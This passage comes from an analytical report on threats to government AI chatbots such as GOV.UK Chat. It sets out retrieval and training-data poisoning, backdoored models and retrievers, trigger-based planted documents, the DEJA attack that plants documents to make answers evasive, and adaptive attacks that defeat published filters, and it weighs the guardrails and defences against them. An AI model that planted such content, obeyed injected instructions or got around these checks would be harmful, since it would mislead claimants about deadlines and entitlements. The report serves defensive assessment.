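Next they used the models' answers in a game. A board shows eight cities, and the model answers seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities. A fixed rule then picks the city that best fits the answers. The rule picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did with the matched models, but it picked the correct city 3.3 to 26.4 points less often, because the muddled answers often fit a third city best.

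A model's answer to the direct question was therefore a poor guide to its decision, even after corrective retraining. In one experiment, the team retrained poisoned models on the correct capitals until they favoured the truth at least 96.4% of the time. In the game, these models then picked the right city on 10.8% of boards, slightly worse than chance, while models that had never learned the false facts reached 88.4% after the same retraining. The poisoned models in that experiment had seen false statements in place of the true ones. When the team put false statements beside true ones, which is closer to the web, accuracy after correction was still 82.7%.

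For example, a model might correctly answer that a VAT return is due one month and seven days after the period ends, but wrongly tell a business with a Sunday deadline that it can file on Monday. A tester who asked only for the rule would miss this error.

A second experiment used real misinformation. During Australia's bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had charged 24 people with deliberately lighting fires, and the figure of 183 covered everyone who had faced some form of legal action. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on the posts and asked it for summaries and briefings about the fires. Arson arrests were presented as fact in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Only seven of those 15 answers included the figure 183, so a search for that number would have missed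 the other eight.

The planted passages made up 1.76% of the training text in the bushfire experiment, about 11,000 times the share used to train Souly and colleagues' largest models. The result shows how a falsehood behaves once a model has learned it, but is little help in estimating how many web pages it would take to plant one in a commercial model.

None of these training experiments used tax or benefit facts, so the number of documents needed to change a model's answer about one is unknown. As with retrieval poisoning, long-standing figures are probably the hardest to change this way. A page that invents next April's benefit rates before the government announces them could supply most of what a model learns about them. The experiments also leave open whether retrieving a correct official passage when a user asks a question would override a falsehood the model learned in training.

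### Suppliers and fine-tuning

GOV.UK Chat depends on its suppliers' training, since DSIT does none itself. The service instructs the model to ignore what it learned in training. This cannot delete that learning, but the passages the service retrieves should help. In the retrieval experiments, models often followed a passage over their own knowledge, which should benefit the public when the passage is true.

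A backdoor would be harder to contain. DSIT lists only one language model for the 2025 pilot, Claude Sonnet 4, so the same model apparently wrote and checked the answers. If a trigger in a question or a retrieved page distorted the answer, it might also distort the check.

The pilot also used a second supplier's model, Amazon's Titan, to compute the search embeddings. *UniC-RAG* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier attack, TrojanRAG, in which the attacker fine-tunes the embedding model so that a trigger in the question retrieves planted texts. The attacker would need access to both the supplier's model and the document collection, so the risk to GOV.UK Chat is remote. There is no sign that either supplier's model carries a backdoor.

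An agency that fine-tunes a model on its own records adds another route for poisoning, one that it controls itself. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. An agency therefore can't count on a large number of clean case notes to offset a few hundred poisoned ones. The poisoned Llama models still refused harmful requests that lacked the trigger, so an ordinary test would not have exposed the fault.

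An outsider would have less control over case notes than the researchers had over the data in these experiments. The researchers wrote both the request and the response in each poisoned example, whereas a claimant supplies only the letter and an official writes the decision. A dishonest official or contractor could write both. Souly and colleagues point out that companies often gather fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate.

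Attackers could reach user feedback more easily. If an agency trained its model to favour answers that users rated highly, a group with many accounts could rate a false answer highly until the model gave it more often. Souly and colleagues cite research in which attackers planted a backdoor through this kind of preference data. GOV.UK Chat also invites feedback, but Which?'s *Government launches AI chatbot* reports the government's assurance that it does not use the service's data to train the underlying models. Under that policy, false ratings could not affect the models' training, though they could mislead the staff who study them.

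## How the attacks combine, and why the wrong advice is hard to notice

Instructions typed into a chat box affect one conversation. A false document can reach everyone who asks about its subject and stays in the collection until somebody removes it, but the model may use true passages instead. An attacker who combines the two can plant text once, rely on the search to deliver it to many people, and include instructions for how the model should use it.

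Xu and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 attack papers in their survey describe attacks with an open-ended target, such as every future question about one subject or as many private records as possible. Only 2 of the 56 papers on defences address targets of that kind. Most defences are designed for a known list of questions, but an agency can't list in advance everything the public will ask.

### An altered question and planted passages

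Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PIDP-Attack*, built one attack from injection and poisoning together. The attacker picks a target question *S* and a false answer to it, then plants five passages built like PoisonedRAG's, with *S* first and support for the false answer after it. The attacker also adds a short ending, δ(*S*), to whatever the user asks. The ending contains *S* and an instruction to answer it. The user's question *q* becomes *q*′, and each planted passage *p*ᵢ joins *S* to a misleading text *b*ᵢ:

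$$q' = q \oplus \delta(S), \qquad p_i = S \oplus b_i$$

The symbol ⊕ means that one text follows the other. *S* appears in both the altered question and the planted passages, so their embeddings are close together. As a result, the search tends to return those passages whatever the user asked. The ending directs the model to *S*, and the passages supply the false answer.

On Natural Questions, the combined attack produced the false answer 96% to 100% of the time across eight models. Altering only the question succeeded 0% of the time, as did planting only general-purpose passages. PoisonedRAG, which plants passages written for a question the attacker already knows, succeeded 80% to 100% of the time. The combined attack's success rate is therefore only a little higher than PoisonedRAG's, but the attacker no longer has to guess what people will ask.

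The added ending also changed what the search returned. The team tested it on a Llama 3.1 model without planting anything, so every passage in the collection was genuine. With the search on, 90% of the model's answers drifted towards the subject of *S*, compared with none when the search was off.

Wang and colleagues tested the attack without guardrails, and some safety-focused models refused to answer under every attack. The attacker needs a way to change questions in transit, such as a compromised browser plug-in or a server that relays messages. An attacker with that access could often change the answers on their way back and skip the poisoning. A claimant would probably notice the attack, because the answer has nothing to do with the question. A fraudster would do better with a target question that suits any conversation, such as which number to call for help.

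### Documents that wait for a topic

Planted documents can reach many users without the attacker changing their questions. *Phantom* (2024) describes an attack that uses a single document, which the search returns only when a question contains a word the attacker chose. The document can make the model refuse to answer, give a negative opinion of a company, or reveal the passages it was working from. If the assistant can send email, the model could send those passages to the attacker.

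Another attack, BadRAG, widens the trigger from a word to a whole subject. *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the attacker collects terms people use to discuss the subject, such as "Governor" and "Red States" for "Republican". A program then adjusts the planted passage so that it matches only questions containing those terms. For Universal Credit, the terms might include "work coach" and "housing costs", so a tester who asked about passports would not see the passage.

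This requires detailed knowledge of the search model. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes BadRAG as requiring access to the model's internal workings, and Phantom as similar. GOV.UK Chat's pilot used a search model hosted by a supplier, so an outsider would have had to tune the passage on another model and hope it still worked.

Tran and colleagues distinguish these attacks from those that build the trigger into a model during training, as TrojanRAG does. Clop and Teglia (2024) used the training-based kind for prompt injection in *Backdoored Retrievers for Prompt Injection Attacks on Retrieval Augmented Generation*. According to *Conflict-Aware Retriever Editing for Knowledge Injection Attacks on LLM-Based RAG Systems* (2026), Clop and Teglia showed that a backdoored search model can repeatedly deliver the attacker's documents, which can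 contain instructions to the language model.

Poisoned training can also make a model more vulnerable to ordinary prompt injection. In *Data Extraction Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Backdoors* (2024), researchers gave a small Google model, Gemma 2B, a backdoor that made it leak the passages it retrieved when a prompt contained a trigger. They then tried three ordinary prompt injections without the trigger. On a set of medical questions, these worked 0.2% to 1.0% of the time against the original model and 16% to 19% of the time against the poisoned one. The researchers suspect that the training strengthened a general tendency to repeat retrieved text.

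*Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods* describes a more deliberate version, in which poisoned fine-tuning examples teach a model to follow injected instructions whenever a trigger is present. The attack defeated earlier training that had taught models to put the operator's instructions first. An agency that fine-tuned a model on poisoned data could therefore lose a defence that its supplier had built in.

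### Answers that never commit

Explicit commands in planted text are easy to notice. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) notes that modern guardrails typically intercept text that tells a model to ignore its instructions. An attacker can instead give the model a reason to be cautious.

Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (*Beyond Explicit Refusals*, 2026) use the term "soft failure" for an answer that reads well and stays on the subject but never commits to the fact the user needs. Their attack, DEJA, plants one document per question. The document opens with the question, continues with related vocabulary that helps the search find it, and ends with text that makes the model hedge. A program tests several versions of the ending on a model, scores the usefulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and rewrites the versions that come closest to 3. A score from 2 to 3.5 counts as a soft failure, and a lower score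 as a refusal or a nearly useless answer. This takes roughly two to three minutes per question.

In one example, a user asks where the film *The Great Outdoors* takes place, and the unpoisoned system answers Bass Lake, California. The planted document says that an invented archival body has found conflicting records. It also suggests that answers should reflect several perspectives, a mild instruction that looks like editorial guidance. The poisoned answer mentions Bass Lake alongside two other lakes and advises the user to consult multiple sources.

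The team used only questions that the unpoisoned system had answered well. It also kept all the genuine passages in the prompt, so the model gave evasive answers even though it had the right information. On FiQA, a set of finance questions, between 94% and 98% of answers from Llama 2 and Mistral models from 2023 became evasive, and none became refusals. Three somewhat newer small models gave evasive answers to 75% to 100% of the finance questions.

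Documents tuned on a Llama 2 model also worked without changes on commercial models. The success rate was 47% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 67% for GPT-4.1 mini and 71% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. All three are well behind the leading models of late 2026, so these rates may not hold for current services. The rates also depend on a language model's judgment. In a separate test with four judges, the success rate ranged from 81% to 91%.

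An evasive answer can make a claimant miss a deadline. In Britain, someone who disagrees with a benefit decision normally has one month to ask the office to reconsider it. Suppose a man receives a decision dated 3 March and asks an assistant on 20 March how long he has. With a clear answer, he would turn to the form that week. Instead, the assistant tells him that time limits vary with the benefit and the circumstances, that sources differ, and that he may wish to speak to an adviser. He books an appointment at an advice charity for 10 April, a week after the deadline. The office can still accept his request, but he now has to persuade it that he had a good reason for being late.

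Nothing in that answer is plainly false, so he has little reason to complain. It also resembles a cautious government assistant's normal behaviour. When a writer for Which?, the consumer organisation, asked GOV.UK Chat how to reduce inheritance tax on her estate, it repeatedly declined to answer, even after she rephrased the question. The service is meant to refuse requests for advice, and a user cannot tell such a refusal from one that an attacker has caused.

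### When the source itself is false

Many RAG services check a draft answer against the retrieved passages before showing it to the user. This tests whether the passages support the answer, but not whether they are true. If a planted page gives the Universal Credit savings limit as £10,000 and the assistant repeats that figure, the answer passes because it matches its source. A user who opens the link finds the same false figure. A stricter check could require all the passages to agree, but a planted passage in the style of CorruptRAG accounts for the disagreement by describing the true figure as outdated.

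Source-matching can still catch a figure that the model invented, or that a user made it produce with a typed instruction, because no passage supports the figure. Poisoning removes that protection by planting a passage that supports the false figure.

Zhang and colleagues tested DEJA against a citation check and two methods that are more elaborate, Chain-of-Verification and Self-RAG. In Chain-of-Verification, the model generates questions to test its draft. Self-RAG uses a model trained to evaluate its own answers and the passages they are based on. The table gives the share of evasive answers, followed by the share that were refusals or nearly useless.

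| Check | Natural Questions | FiQA (finance) | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% / 0% | 95% / 0% | 82% / 4% |
| Citation check | 86% / 0% | 93% / 0% | 82% / 5% |
| Chain-of-Verification | 62% / 1% | 77% / 0% | 57% / 8% |
| Self-RAG | 67% / 9% | 68% / 24% | 60% / 25% |

The citation check made almost no difference on finance questions, because the hedged answers accurately reflected the planted document. Self-RAG seems to do much better until refusals are counted. With refusals included, 92% of users asking finance questions would still have gone without a useful answer. Chain-of-Verification helped more, though most answers remained evasive on all three sets.

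### Hidden among ordinary mistakes

Assistants make mistakes even when nobody attacks them, so a poisoned answer can easily pass for an ordinary error. The Government Digital Service reports that GOV.UK Chat's accuracy rose from 76% in its earliest benchmark to 90% across all topics. Subject experts and automated tools rated the answers, and an answer counted as accurate only if it met all the standards of published GOV.UK content. Many of the inaccurate answers covered only part of the question. The agency does not state how many answers the 90% figure is based on.

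Automated rating can have the same weakness as a citation check, because a tool that checks answers against a poisoned page would accept wrong answers that agree with that page.

LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes the group's May 2026 tests of the chatbot on common tax questions. The chatbot correctly explained that £5,000 of bank interest is below the £10,000 level at which savings income requires a tax return. It wrongly said that someone who gave a house to their sister would owe no capital gains tax, although such a gift can produce a tax bill. It also said that a person with a £33,000 pension would not have to give back their winter fuel payment, which is right only if other income doesn't take the total over £35,000. The answer then suggested checking this, but a reader who stopped at the first line would miss that advice. LITRG's results suggested an accuracy below 90%,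 but its sample was much smaller and covered only tax.

In a Which? test on rental income, the chatbot's main problem was omissions. It correctly explained that the first £1,000 is tax-free, but didn't mention that a landlord must choose between this allowance and deducting actual expenses. It also left out new digital reporting rules that had applied to some landlords since April.

Dan Neidle, founder of the think tank Tax Policy Associates, asked a government AI chatbot whether a £1,000 pay rise from £99,000 would affect his tax-free childcare. LBC's *New government AI chatbot accused of offering 'misleading' tax advice* reports that the chatbot said he would still be eligible because "the scheme does not have an upper income limit". A parent actually loses eligibility when their income goes over £100,000. The chatbot's conclusion may have been right, since a rise to exactly £100,000 would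 not exceed that limit. But a parent who believed the explanation could accept a slightly larger rise, or forget about some savings interest, and lose the support.

None of these errors is evidence of an attack, but a planted page stating that the childcare scheme has no income limit could have produced the same sentence that Neidle received. An investigator would need the passages the model read to tell an attack from an ordinary error. If those passages were correct, the model made the mistake. If one was false, the page's editing history might show who changed it and when.

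Human advisers also make a lot of mistakes. Cohn (2026), in *IRS Taxpayer Assistance Centers provided wrong answers*, reports that staff at the US tax agency's walk-in centres gave visiting inspectors incorrect advice nearly half the time. The inspectors chose from three general tax questions. CPA Practice Advisor's *TIGTA Made 91 Surprise Visits to IRS Taxpayer Assistance Centers* reports that staff wrongly answered one of them, about recovering a share of a joint refund, on 20 visits. These figures can't be compared directly with GOV.UK Chat's 90%, because the questions and the standard of accuracy were different. Still, an adviser's misunderstanding affects only the people who see that adviser, while a single false page can mislead everyone who asks the assistant about its subject.

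### How many bad answers a review would find

An agency can look for an attack by reading a sample of past answers. In the web pilot of GOV.UK Chat, people asked 23,838 questions, and the Government Digital Service's staff reviewed 1,084 pairs of questions and answers. The agency does not say that it chose them at random, but suppose it had, and suppose an attacker had poisoned a topic that made up 0.5% of the questions:

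$$0.005\times 23{,}838\approx 119 \qquad\qquad 119\times\frac{1{,}084}{23{,}838}\approx 5.4$$

The topic would have received about 119 questions, and the review would have included about five of them. If the false passage changed 45% of the answers, as in the earlier savings example, the reviewers would see two or three poisoned answers on average, and there is about an 8% chance that they would see none.

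They would also see many ordinary errors. At 90% accuracy, about 108 of the 1,084 answers reviewed would be inaccurate, including the two or three poisoned ones. The overall score would not reveal the attack either, because even if every answer on the topic became wrong, accuracy would fall by less than half a percentage point, and a random sample of this size has a margin of error of nearly two points.

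Reviewers who already suspected the topic could read all 119 answers with about a ninth of the work. They could then easily see a cluster of identical errors, especially if the errors all came from the same page. Complaints or a change in usage figures could lead an agency to suspect the topic, if it collects them properly.

The US tax agency did not. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) examined the chat services of the agency's collection arm, which deals with unpaid tax and missing returns. TIGTA's *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026) found that the data used to measure the services' performance were unreliable. One report showed an employee handling 603 live chats at once, on a system that allowed three. For 2023 and 2024, the statistics listed 635,684 outcomes for 613,056 chats. Managers knew the numbers did not match but had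 not investigated why.

Most of these faults concern chats with human staff. The automated chatbot gives scripted replies and does not use generative AI, so prompt injection in the sense used here does not apply to it. However, of the 53 search terms that TIGTA tried, 44 got an inadequate response or were not recognised, and some returned computer code. Sessions ended with a question about whether the information had helped and a message thanking users for feedback that would improve the service, but officials told TIGTA that they neither collected nor reviewed the responses.

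The agency accepted all nine of TIGTA's recommendations and said it had corrected the inadequate replies. But if someone had altered the chatbot's scripts during that period, thousands of users could have reported that the answers didn't help without anyone at the agency reading their feedback.

### Who bears the loss

A British taxpayer who acts on a wrong answer still owes the correct tax. Which? explains that they may also face a penalty for missing a deadline or paying the wrong amount. HMRC may be bound by its own incorrect advice only if it was reasonable for the taxpayer to rely on that advice and enforcing the law would be so unfair as to be an abuse of power. HMRC considers whether the advice was clear and unconditional, whether it influenced what the taxpayer did, and whether the taxpayer would be worse off.

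GOV.UK Chat repeatedly reminds users to check the linked guidance, which makes that argument difficult, and Which? thinks a chatbot error is unlikely to overturn a penalty. The Government Digital Service runs GOV.UK Chat, so a taxpayer might also first have to show that the chatbot's answer counts as HMRC's advice. Someone misled by a commercial chatbot would have no official advice to point to.

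Poisoning could strengthen the taxpayer's case if the false statement was on the official page itself, because a taxpayer who followed the link and read the page did what the warnings asked. They would need proof, since officials would presumably have corrected the page by the time a penalty arrived. LITRG advises users to take screenshots of the chatbot's answers, and a screenshot of the linked page would be at least as useful.

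A wrong answer about benefits can lead to an overpayment or stop someone from claiming. British law allows the government to recover overpaid Universal Credit even when an official mistake caused the overpayment, although it can choose not to. Someone who doesn't claim because they were given a false savings limit loses money each month, and a later claim can be backdated by at most one month, and only in limited circumstances.

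People who receive evasive answers have the weakest case. The man who missed his deadline after 20 March has a screenshot of an assistant telling him that time limits vary and to consult an adviser. Even if the tax authority's test applied to benefits, he would have no clear and unconditional statement to rely on.

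## Filters on questions and answers

People who act on a bad answer may struggle to recover what they lose, so an operator has good reason to block the answer before users see it. GOV.UK Chat tries to do this with a pattern check on the question, a language model that looks for jailbreaks, the router, and another model call that inspects the draft answer.

### GOV.UK Chat's checks in order

The pattern check mainly protects privacy. It uses regular expressions, which describe patterns of characters. Characters on both sides of an @ sign, followed by a dot and more characters, count as an email address, and 16 digits in a row count as a payment card number. DSIT explains that the software saves a question only after it passes, so a card number that the check catches never enters the 12-month store. Because the check matches patterns rather than meaning, it would presumably reject a question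 from a pensioner who pastes in a phone number from a text message and asks whether it belongs to the tax office, but accept one from someone who spells out their own number in words. DSIT expects the later check on the answer to catch most personal data that this one misses.

Next, a component called JailbreakChecker sends the question to a language model, which returns a pass or a fail. The developers' page *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* mentions that a check on the question might also look for attempts to expose the system prompt. A model can recognise a rephrased trick that a list of banned phrases would miss. But it has to read the attacker's words to judge them, so the attacker can try to mislead the checker as well. JailbreakChecker examines only the user's question, so it would not check an instruction hidden in a guidance page.

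The router then sorts the messages that pass and, according to the Government Digital Service, keeps harmful and irrelevant ones away from the part of the system that writes answers. An attacker's message therefore has to look like a question about government guidance to reach that part.

Finally, another model call checks the draft answer against a numbered list of rules. According to the developers' page, the rules exclude, for example, personal data, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric. The model returns either a pass or the numbers of the broken rules, which the program converts into names that staff can read. A false savings limit copied from a poisoned page would break none of these example rules and would also pass a comparison with its source.

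### Why one check covers all the rules

The answer check dates from 2024, when red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) found several problems that the developers didn't think they could fix by rewording the system prompt. *Output guardrails* (2024), a decision record from that July, compares three ways to build the check.

One option was a separate model call for each rule. Staff could see exactly which rule had failed and use a different model for each, but every answer would need several calls, which would cost more, take longer and use more of the supplier's traffic allowance. A single call covering all the rules would be cheaper and faster, but staff would find it harder to see why an answer failed, and the model might mishandle such a complicated prompt. The third option was to fine-tune a model for the job. This would probably be more accurate, but it would need a large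 set of examples and fresh training whenever the rules changed.

The developers chose the single call, using OpenAI's GPT-4o, because it had done well in accuracy tests and they had a deadline for a live pilot. They acknowledged that they had not studied whether the order of the rules in the prompt affected the result. They worried most about false alarms, which would block useful answers. Because the pilot was closed, they accepted that some inappropriate answers might get through. That reason no longer applied when the service opened to all users of the app in 2026. By then the service used Anthropic's models. The current documentation still describes a combined check, but the check now reports which rules an answer broke.

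The developers also considered telling users which rule an answer had failed, but chose a single general message. This gives a claimant little help in rephrasing a question. It also gives an attacker less information about the rules, though that isn't among the recorded reasons for the choice.

The check slows the service down because it needs a finished answer. GOV.UK Chat took 10.7 seconds on average in testing, and users were more satisfied when the team simulated faster replies. The Government Digital Service is therefore considering streaming, which shows an answer as the model writes it. If answers were streamed with the present check, a claimant could read "you can ignore that letter" before it had been checked. The program could check each sentence before showing it, but that would take more model calls, and each check would leave out the text that followed. Or it could show the whole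 answer and withdraw it if it failed the check, but by then the user might have acted on it or taken a screenshot. The agency has not said which approach it prefers, only that some guardrails would need substantial redesign work.

### The 508 jailbreak attempts

Users made 508 attempts to jailbreak GOV.UK Chat during its two public pilots, and the Government Digital Service reports that the guardrails stopped all of them. The pilots received 26,508 questions, so about one in 52 was a jailbreak attempt. Baroness Lloyd of Effra gave a similar account of the October 2025 pilot in a written answer to the House of Lords, which Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces.

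Zero successes in 508 attempts doesn't mean that the chance of success is zero. Suppose every attempt had the same chance *p* of working, independently of the others. The chance that all 508 would fail is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 508 times. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{508}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{508}\approx 0.6\%$$

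Given this record, the success rate could be as high as about one in 170. At that rate, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 45% chance of succeeding at least once.

Even this limit depends on assumptions that probably don't hold. The agency doesn't explain how it counted the attempts. If it counted only the messages that JailbreakChecker rejected, a perfect record was guaranteed, because any message that fooled the checker would have been counted as an ordinary question. Staff might have found such messages when they read the logs. They scored answers to about half the questions in the app pilot, but fewer than 5% in the much larger web pilot. Automated monitoring also flags possible problems for people to review. People would probably have noticed a spectacular failure, but they could have missed a mild one.

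The count could also include innocent questions that the checker misjudged. If half of the 508 were innocent, the upper limit would double to 1.2%. The total combines results from different versions of the service, since the developers changed models and improved the system between pilots.

A bigger problem is that the attempts came from participants the agency recruited, only 641 of them in the second pilot. Some evidently tried to make the chatbot misbehave, but they had little to gain, and probably few kept at it for days. The result is good evidence that the guardrails can handle casual mischief, but much weaker evidence that they can stop someone who studies the service and has a reason to persist. OpenAI similarly cautions, in the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that an absence of observed failures in its own alignment tests does not establish reliability across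 settings.

Professional red-teamers from two government teams, the AI Security Institute and the Incubator for AI, gave Chat a harder test by attacking it during its development. The institute, which also advised on the guardrails, found Chat resilient overall but did not guarantee that it would withstand every attempt. The number of attempts and the hours spent were not published. Computer Weekly reports that the institute found some way past the protections of every AI system it tested. However, the time its staff needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of forbidden request, rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models. Several hours of expert work would deter most pranksters, but not a criminal group that expected to make money.

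### CivicShield

*CivicShield* (Patil, 2026) proposes a seven-layer defence for government chatbots and tests four layers in a simulation. One layer undoes disguises, such as digits in place of letters, and then looks for known attack phrases. Another compares the embedding of each message with those of typical attacks and typical questions about government services. The other two follow the whole conversation, one by keeping a running risk score and the other by looking for unusual patterns.

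The simulation covered 1,436 scenarios, 716 of them attacks and 720 harmless. The layers flagged 72.9% of the attacks and 13.8% of the harmless scenarios. Patil then added a softer response, which blocks a flagged message only if there is further evidence against it, such as a second suspicious message in the same conversation, and otherwise lets it through under closer monitoring. This cut the share of harmless scenarios blocked to 2.9%.

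The 72.9% and the 2.9% measure different things, though. Under the softer response, the system blocked only 29.3% of attacks and let another 43.6% continue under monitoring. The full design would send those messages to a comparison between several models and to human reviewers, but the simulation included neither.

All the false alarms came from the 150 harmless multi-turn conversations about government services, the kind a benefits assistant is meant to handle. The system blocked 14% of these conversations. Patil had put security-related wording into 40% of the 150 to make the test harder, so the system might block ordinary claimants less often.

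Results were weaker on attacks that Patil had not written. The layers flagged 76.7% of his own imitations of HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, but 71.2% of the real ones. For JailbreakBench, a similar set, they flagged 70% of his imitations but 47% of the real requests. They caught all ten JailbreakBench requests about malware and hacking but only four of the ten about fraud and deception, which a tax office has more reason to worry about. Patil attributes the gap to the embedding comparison, whose example attacks mostly use hacking vocabulary.

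CivicShield did best against requests made in stages, catching all 70 conversations that gradually escalated or drifted towards a forbidden subject. It usually flagged the escalating ones around the fifth message, well before the harmful request. Patil generated these conversations himself, and there was no comparable outside test.

### A layered filter for RAG chatbots

CivicShield's simulated layers inspect what the user types. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) describes layers that also inspect the documents the search returns. The first layer screens the question with a list of attack patterns and a trained classifier. The second scans each retrieved passage for suspicious instructions, labels every part of the prompt by its source, and gives the model an order of priority among the sources. The third checks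 the answer for text that closely matches the system prompt, for harmful content, and for signs that the model has abandoned its assigned role.

The team tested the design on a customer-support chatbot with 500 documents, using GPT-4o and two small open models. The test set contained 284 attacks and 224 harmless questions.

| Layers switched on | Attack success rate | Harmless questions blocked or altered |
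|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 0% |
| Question screening only | 44.2% | 5.1% |
| Passage scanning and source ranking only | 51.8% | 1.3% |
| Answer checking only | 38.6% | 6.7% |
| All three | 11.3% | 4.8% |

The layers complement each other. Question screening alone reduced the success rate to about 62% of its original level, passage scanning and source ranking to 73%, and answer checking to 54%. If each layer had the same proportional effect when combined with the others, the result would be

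$$71.4\%\times 0.62\times 0.73\times 0.54\approx 17\%$$

The measured rate was lower, at 11.3%. That makes sense because question screening can't detect attacks hidden in documents, but the scan of retrieved passages can. The whole filter added about 61 milliseconds to each answer, which is very little compared with GOV.UK Chat's 10.7 seconds.

The false-alarm figure looks doubtful. The full system reportedly interfered with fewer harmless questions than question screening did alone, but later layers can't release a question that screening has already stopped. Ahmed and colleagues explain that source ranking leaves fewer injections for the answer check to deal with, but that doesn't explain why fewer harmless questions would be affected. The attack sources listed in the data description also add up to 2,240 attacks, while the stated total is 2,840.

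Even a false-alarm rate of 4.8% would affect many legitimate users of a public service, because most users are not attackers. In the GOV.UK Chat pilots, which received 26,000 ordinary questions and 508 attempted attacks, this filter would have interfered with about 1,250 ordinary questions to stop about 450 attacks. Nearly three-quarters of the questions it stopped would have been ordinary ones. The Government Digital Service has not published a false-alarm rate for its own checks, but it reports that Chat answers 88% of the questions within its scope. Some of the other 12% may be false alarms.

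Ahmed and colleagues examined the 32 attacks that got through and found that 12 used wording unlike anything the classifier had learned. Eight hid a mild suggestion rather than an open command in a document, much as DEJA does to produce evasive answers. Five spread the attack over several messages. The team acknowledges that its attackers did not know about the defence or adjust to it.

### When attackers adapt

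An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence and adjusted until it works. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, used such attacks on 12 published defences, including filters, special prompts, extra training, and hidden tests meant to reveal whether a text had taken control of the model. In the original evaluations, attacks had success rates near zero against most of these defences. The adaptive attacks beat all 12, most of them more than 90% of the time.

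In this method, the attacker tries a text, sees how close it came to working, revises it and tries again. A person can do this, and a program can do it thousands of times. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition in which more than 500 participants together succeeded in every scenario. The team's automated search succeeded 69% of the time on a selected group of those scenarios. Three of the four filters tested let through more than 90% of the automated attacks, and the fourth let through 71%.

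These conditions favoured the attacker more than a government chatbot would. The team did not tightly limit computing power, and its program had access to each filter's confidence score, which it could use to check whether a revision had helped. A GOV.UK Chat user sees only a refusal. DSIT also has an administration system that highlights malicious use, so hundreds of similar messages from one person could attract attention. However, the human competitors also often had limited information and still got past the defences.

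Many of the successful attacks looked like ordinary business messages, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block many harmless messages. The problem would be worse in a benefits office, where genuine letters are full of requests. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters worth having because they are easy to install and stop simple attacks.

Patil knew of these findings and argues that layers borrowed from different fields are less likely to fail together. The idea is reasonable, but his results so far give it little support. For 43.6% of the attacks, the embedding comparison was the only layer that caught them, while the two layers that follow the conversation together added 0.4%. An attacker who learned to get past the embedding comparison would get past most of the defence. Neither CivicShield's detection rate nor the layered filter's 11.3% shows how these defences would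 perform against an attacker who had practised.

### Training a model to rank instructions

Filters do not change the main model, but developers can also train the model to resist injected instructions by teaching it that some sources outrank others. They give it many examples in which the sources conflict and reward it for following the right one. In a benefits assistant, the operator's prompt might forbid estimates of an award, while a retrieved letter contains an instruction to provide one. The assistant should follow the operator's rule and treat the instruction only as part of the letter's content.

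This requires the model to identify the source of each piece of text. Besides labelling retrieved text, developers can set it off with unusual separators or repeat the user's request after it to keep the model on task. An operator can add such marks without retraining the model, as Ahmed and colleagues did, but training makes the model more likely to follow them.

The ranking has to fit the service. Ahmed and colleagues place retrieved documents above the user, which may suit GOV.UK Chat, where officials write the documents. In an agency assistant, the same ranking would wrongly place a claimant's letter above the caseworker asking about it.

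Marking and training both did badly against adaptive attacks. Nasr and colleagues tested two defenses that mark or repeat text. A standard set of attacks had success rates as low as 1% against these defenses, but the team's own attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist injection, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. The team attributes this to training on a fixed collection of attacks, which taught such models to resist those particular attacks. In earlier research on image recognition, training produced real resistance only when a program kept generating new attacks during the training.

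OpenAI has since built an automated attacker called GPT-Red, trained through self-play, in which a model improves by competing in repeated rounds, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. An attacker that keeps learning is a much better test than a fixed list of attacks. In August 2026, GPT-Red succeeded in about 0.05% of direct attacks against GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's models. Instructions hidden in emails, web pages, files and other material succeeded 3.77% of the time on average in OpenAI's tests. The rate for direct attacks is more relevant to a public information service, and the rate for hidden instructions is more relevant to an agency assistant that reads letters from strangers.

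### Injection results from 2026

AI companies now publish injection results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 appeared on 24 July. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes its results on a test of indirect injection. The security company Gray Swan developed the test, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The table shows how often an attacker succeeded at least once in 15 attempts.

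| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

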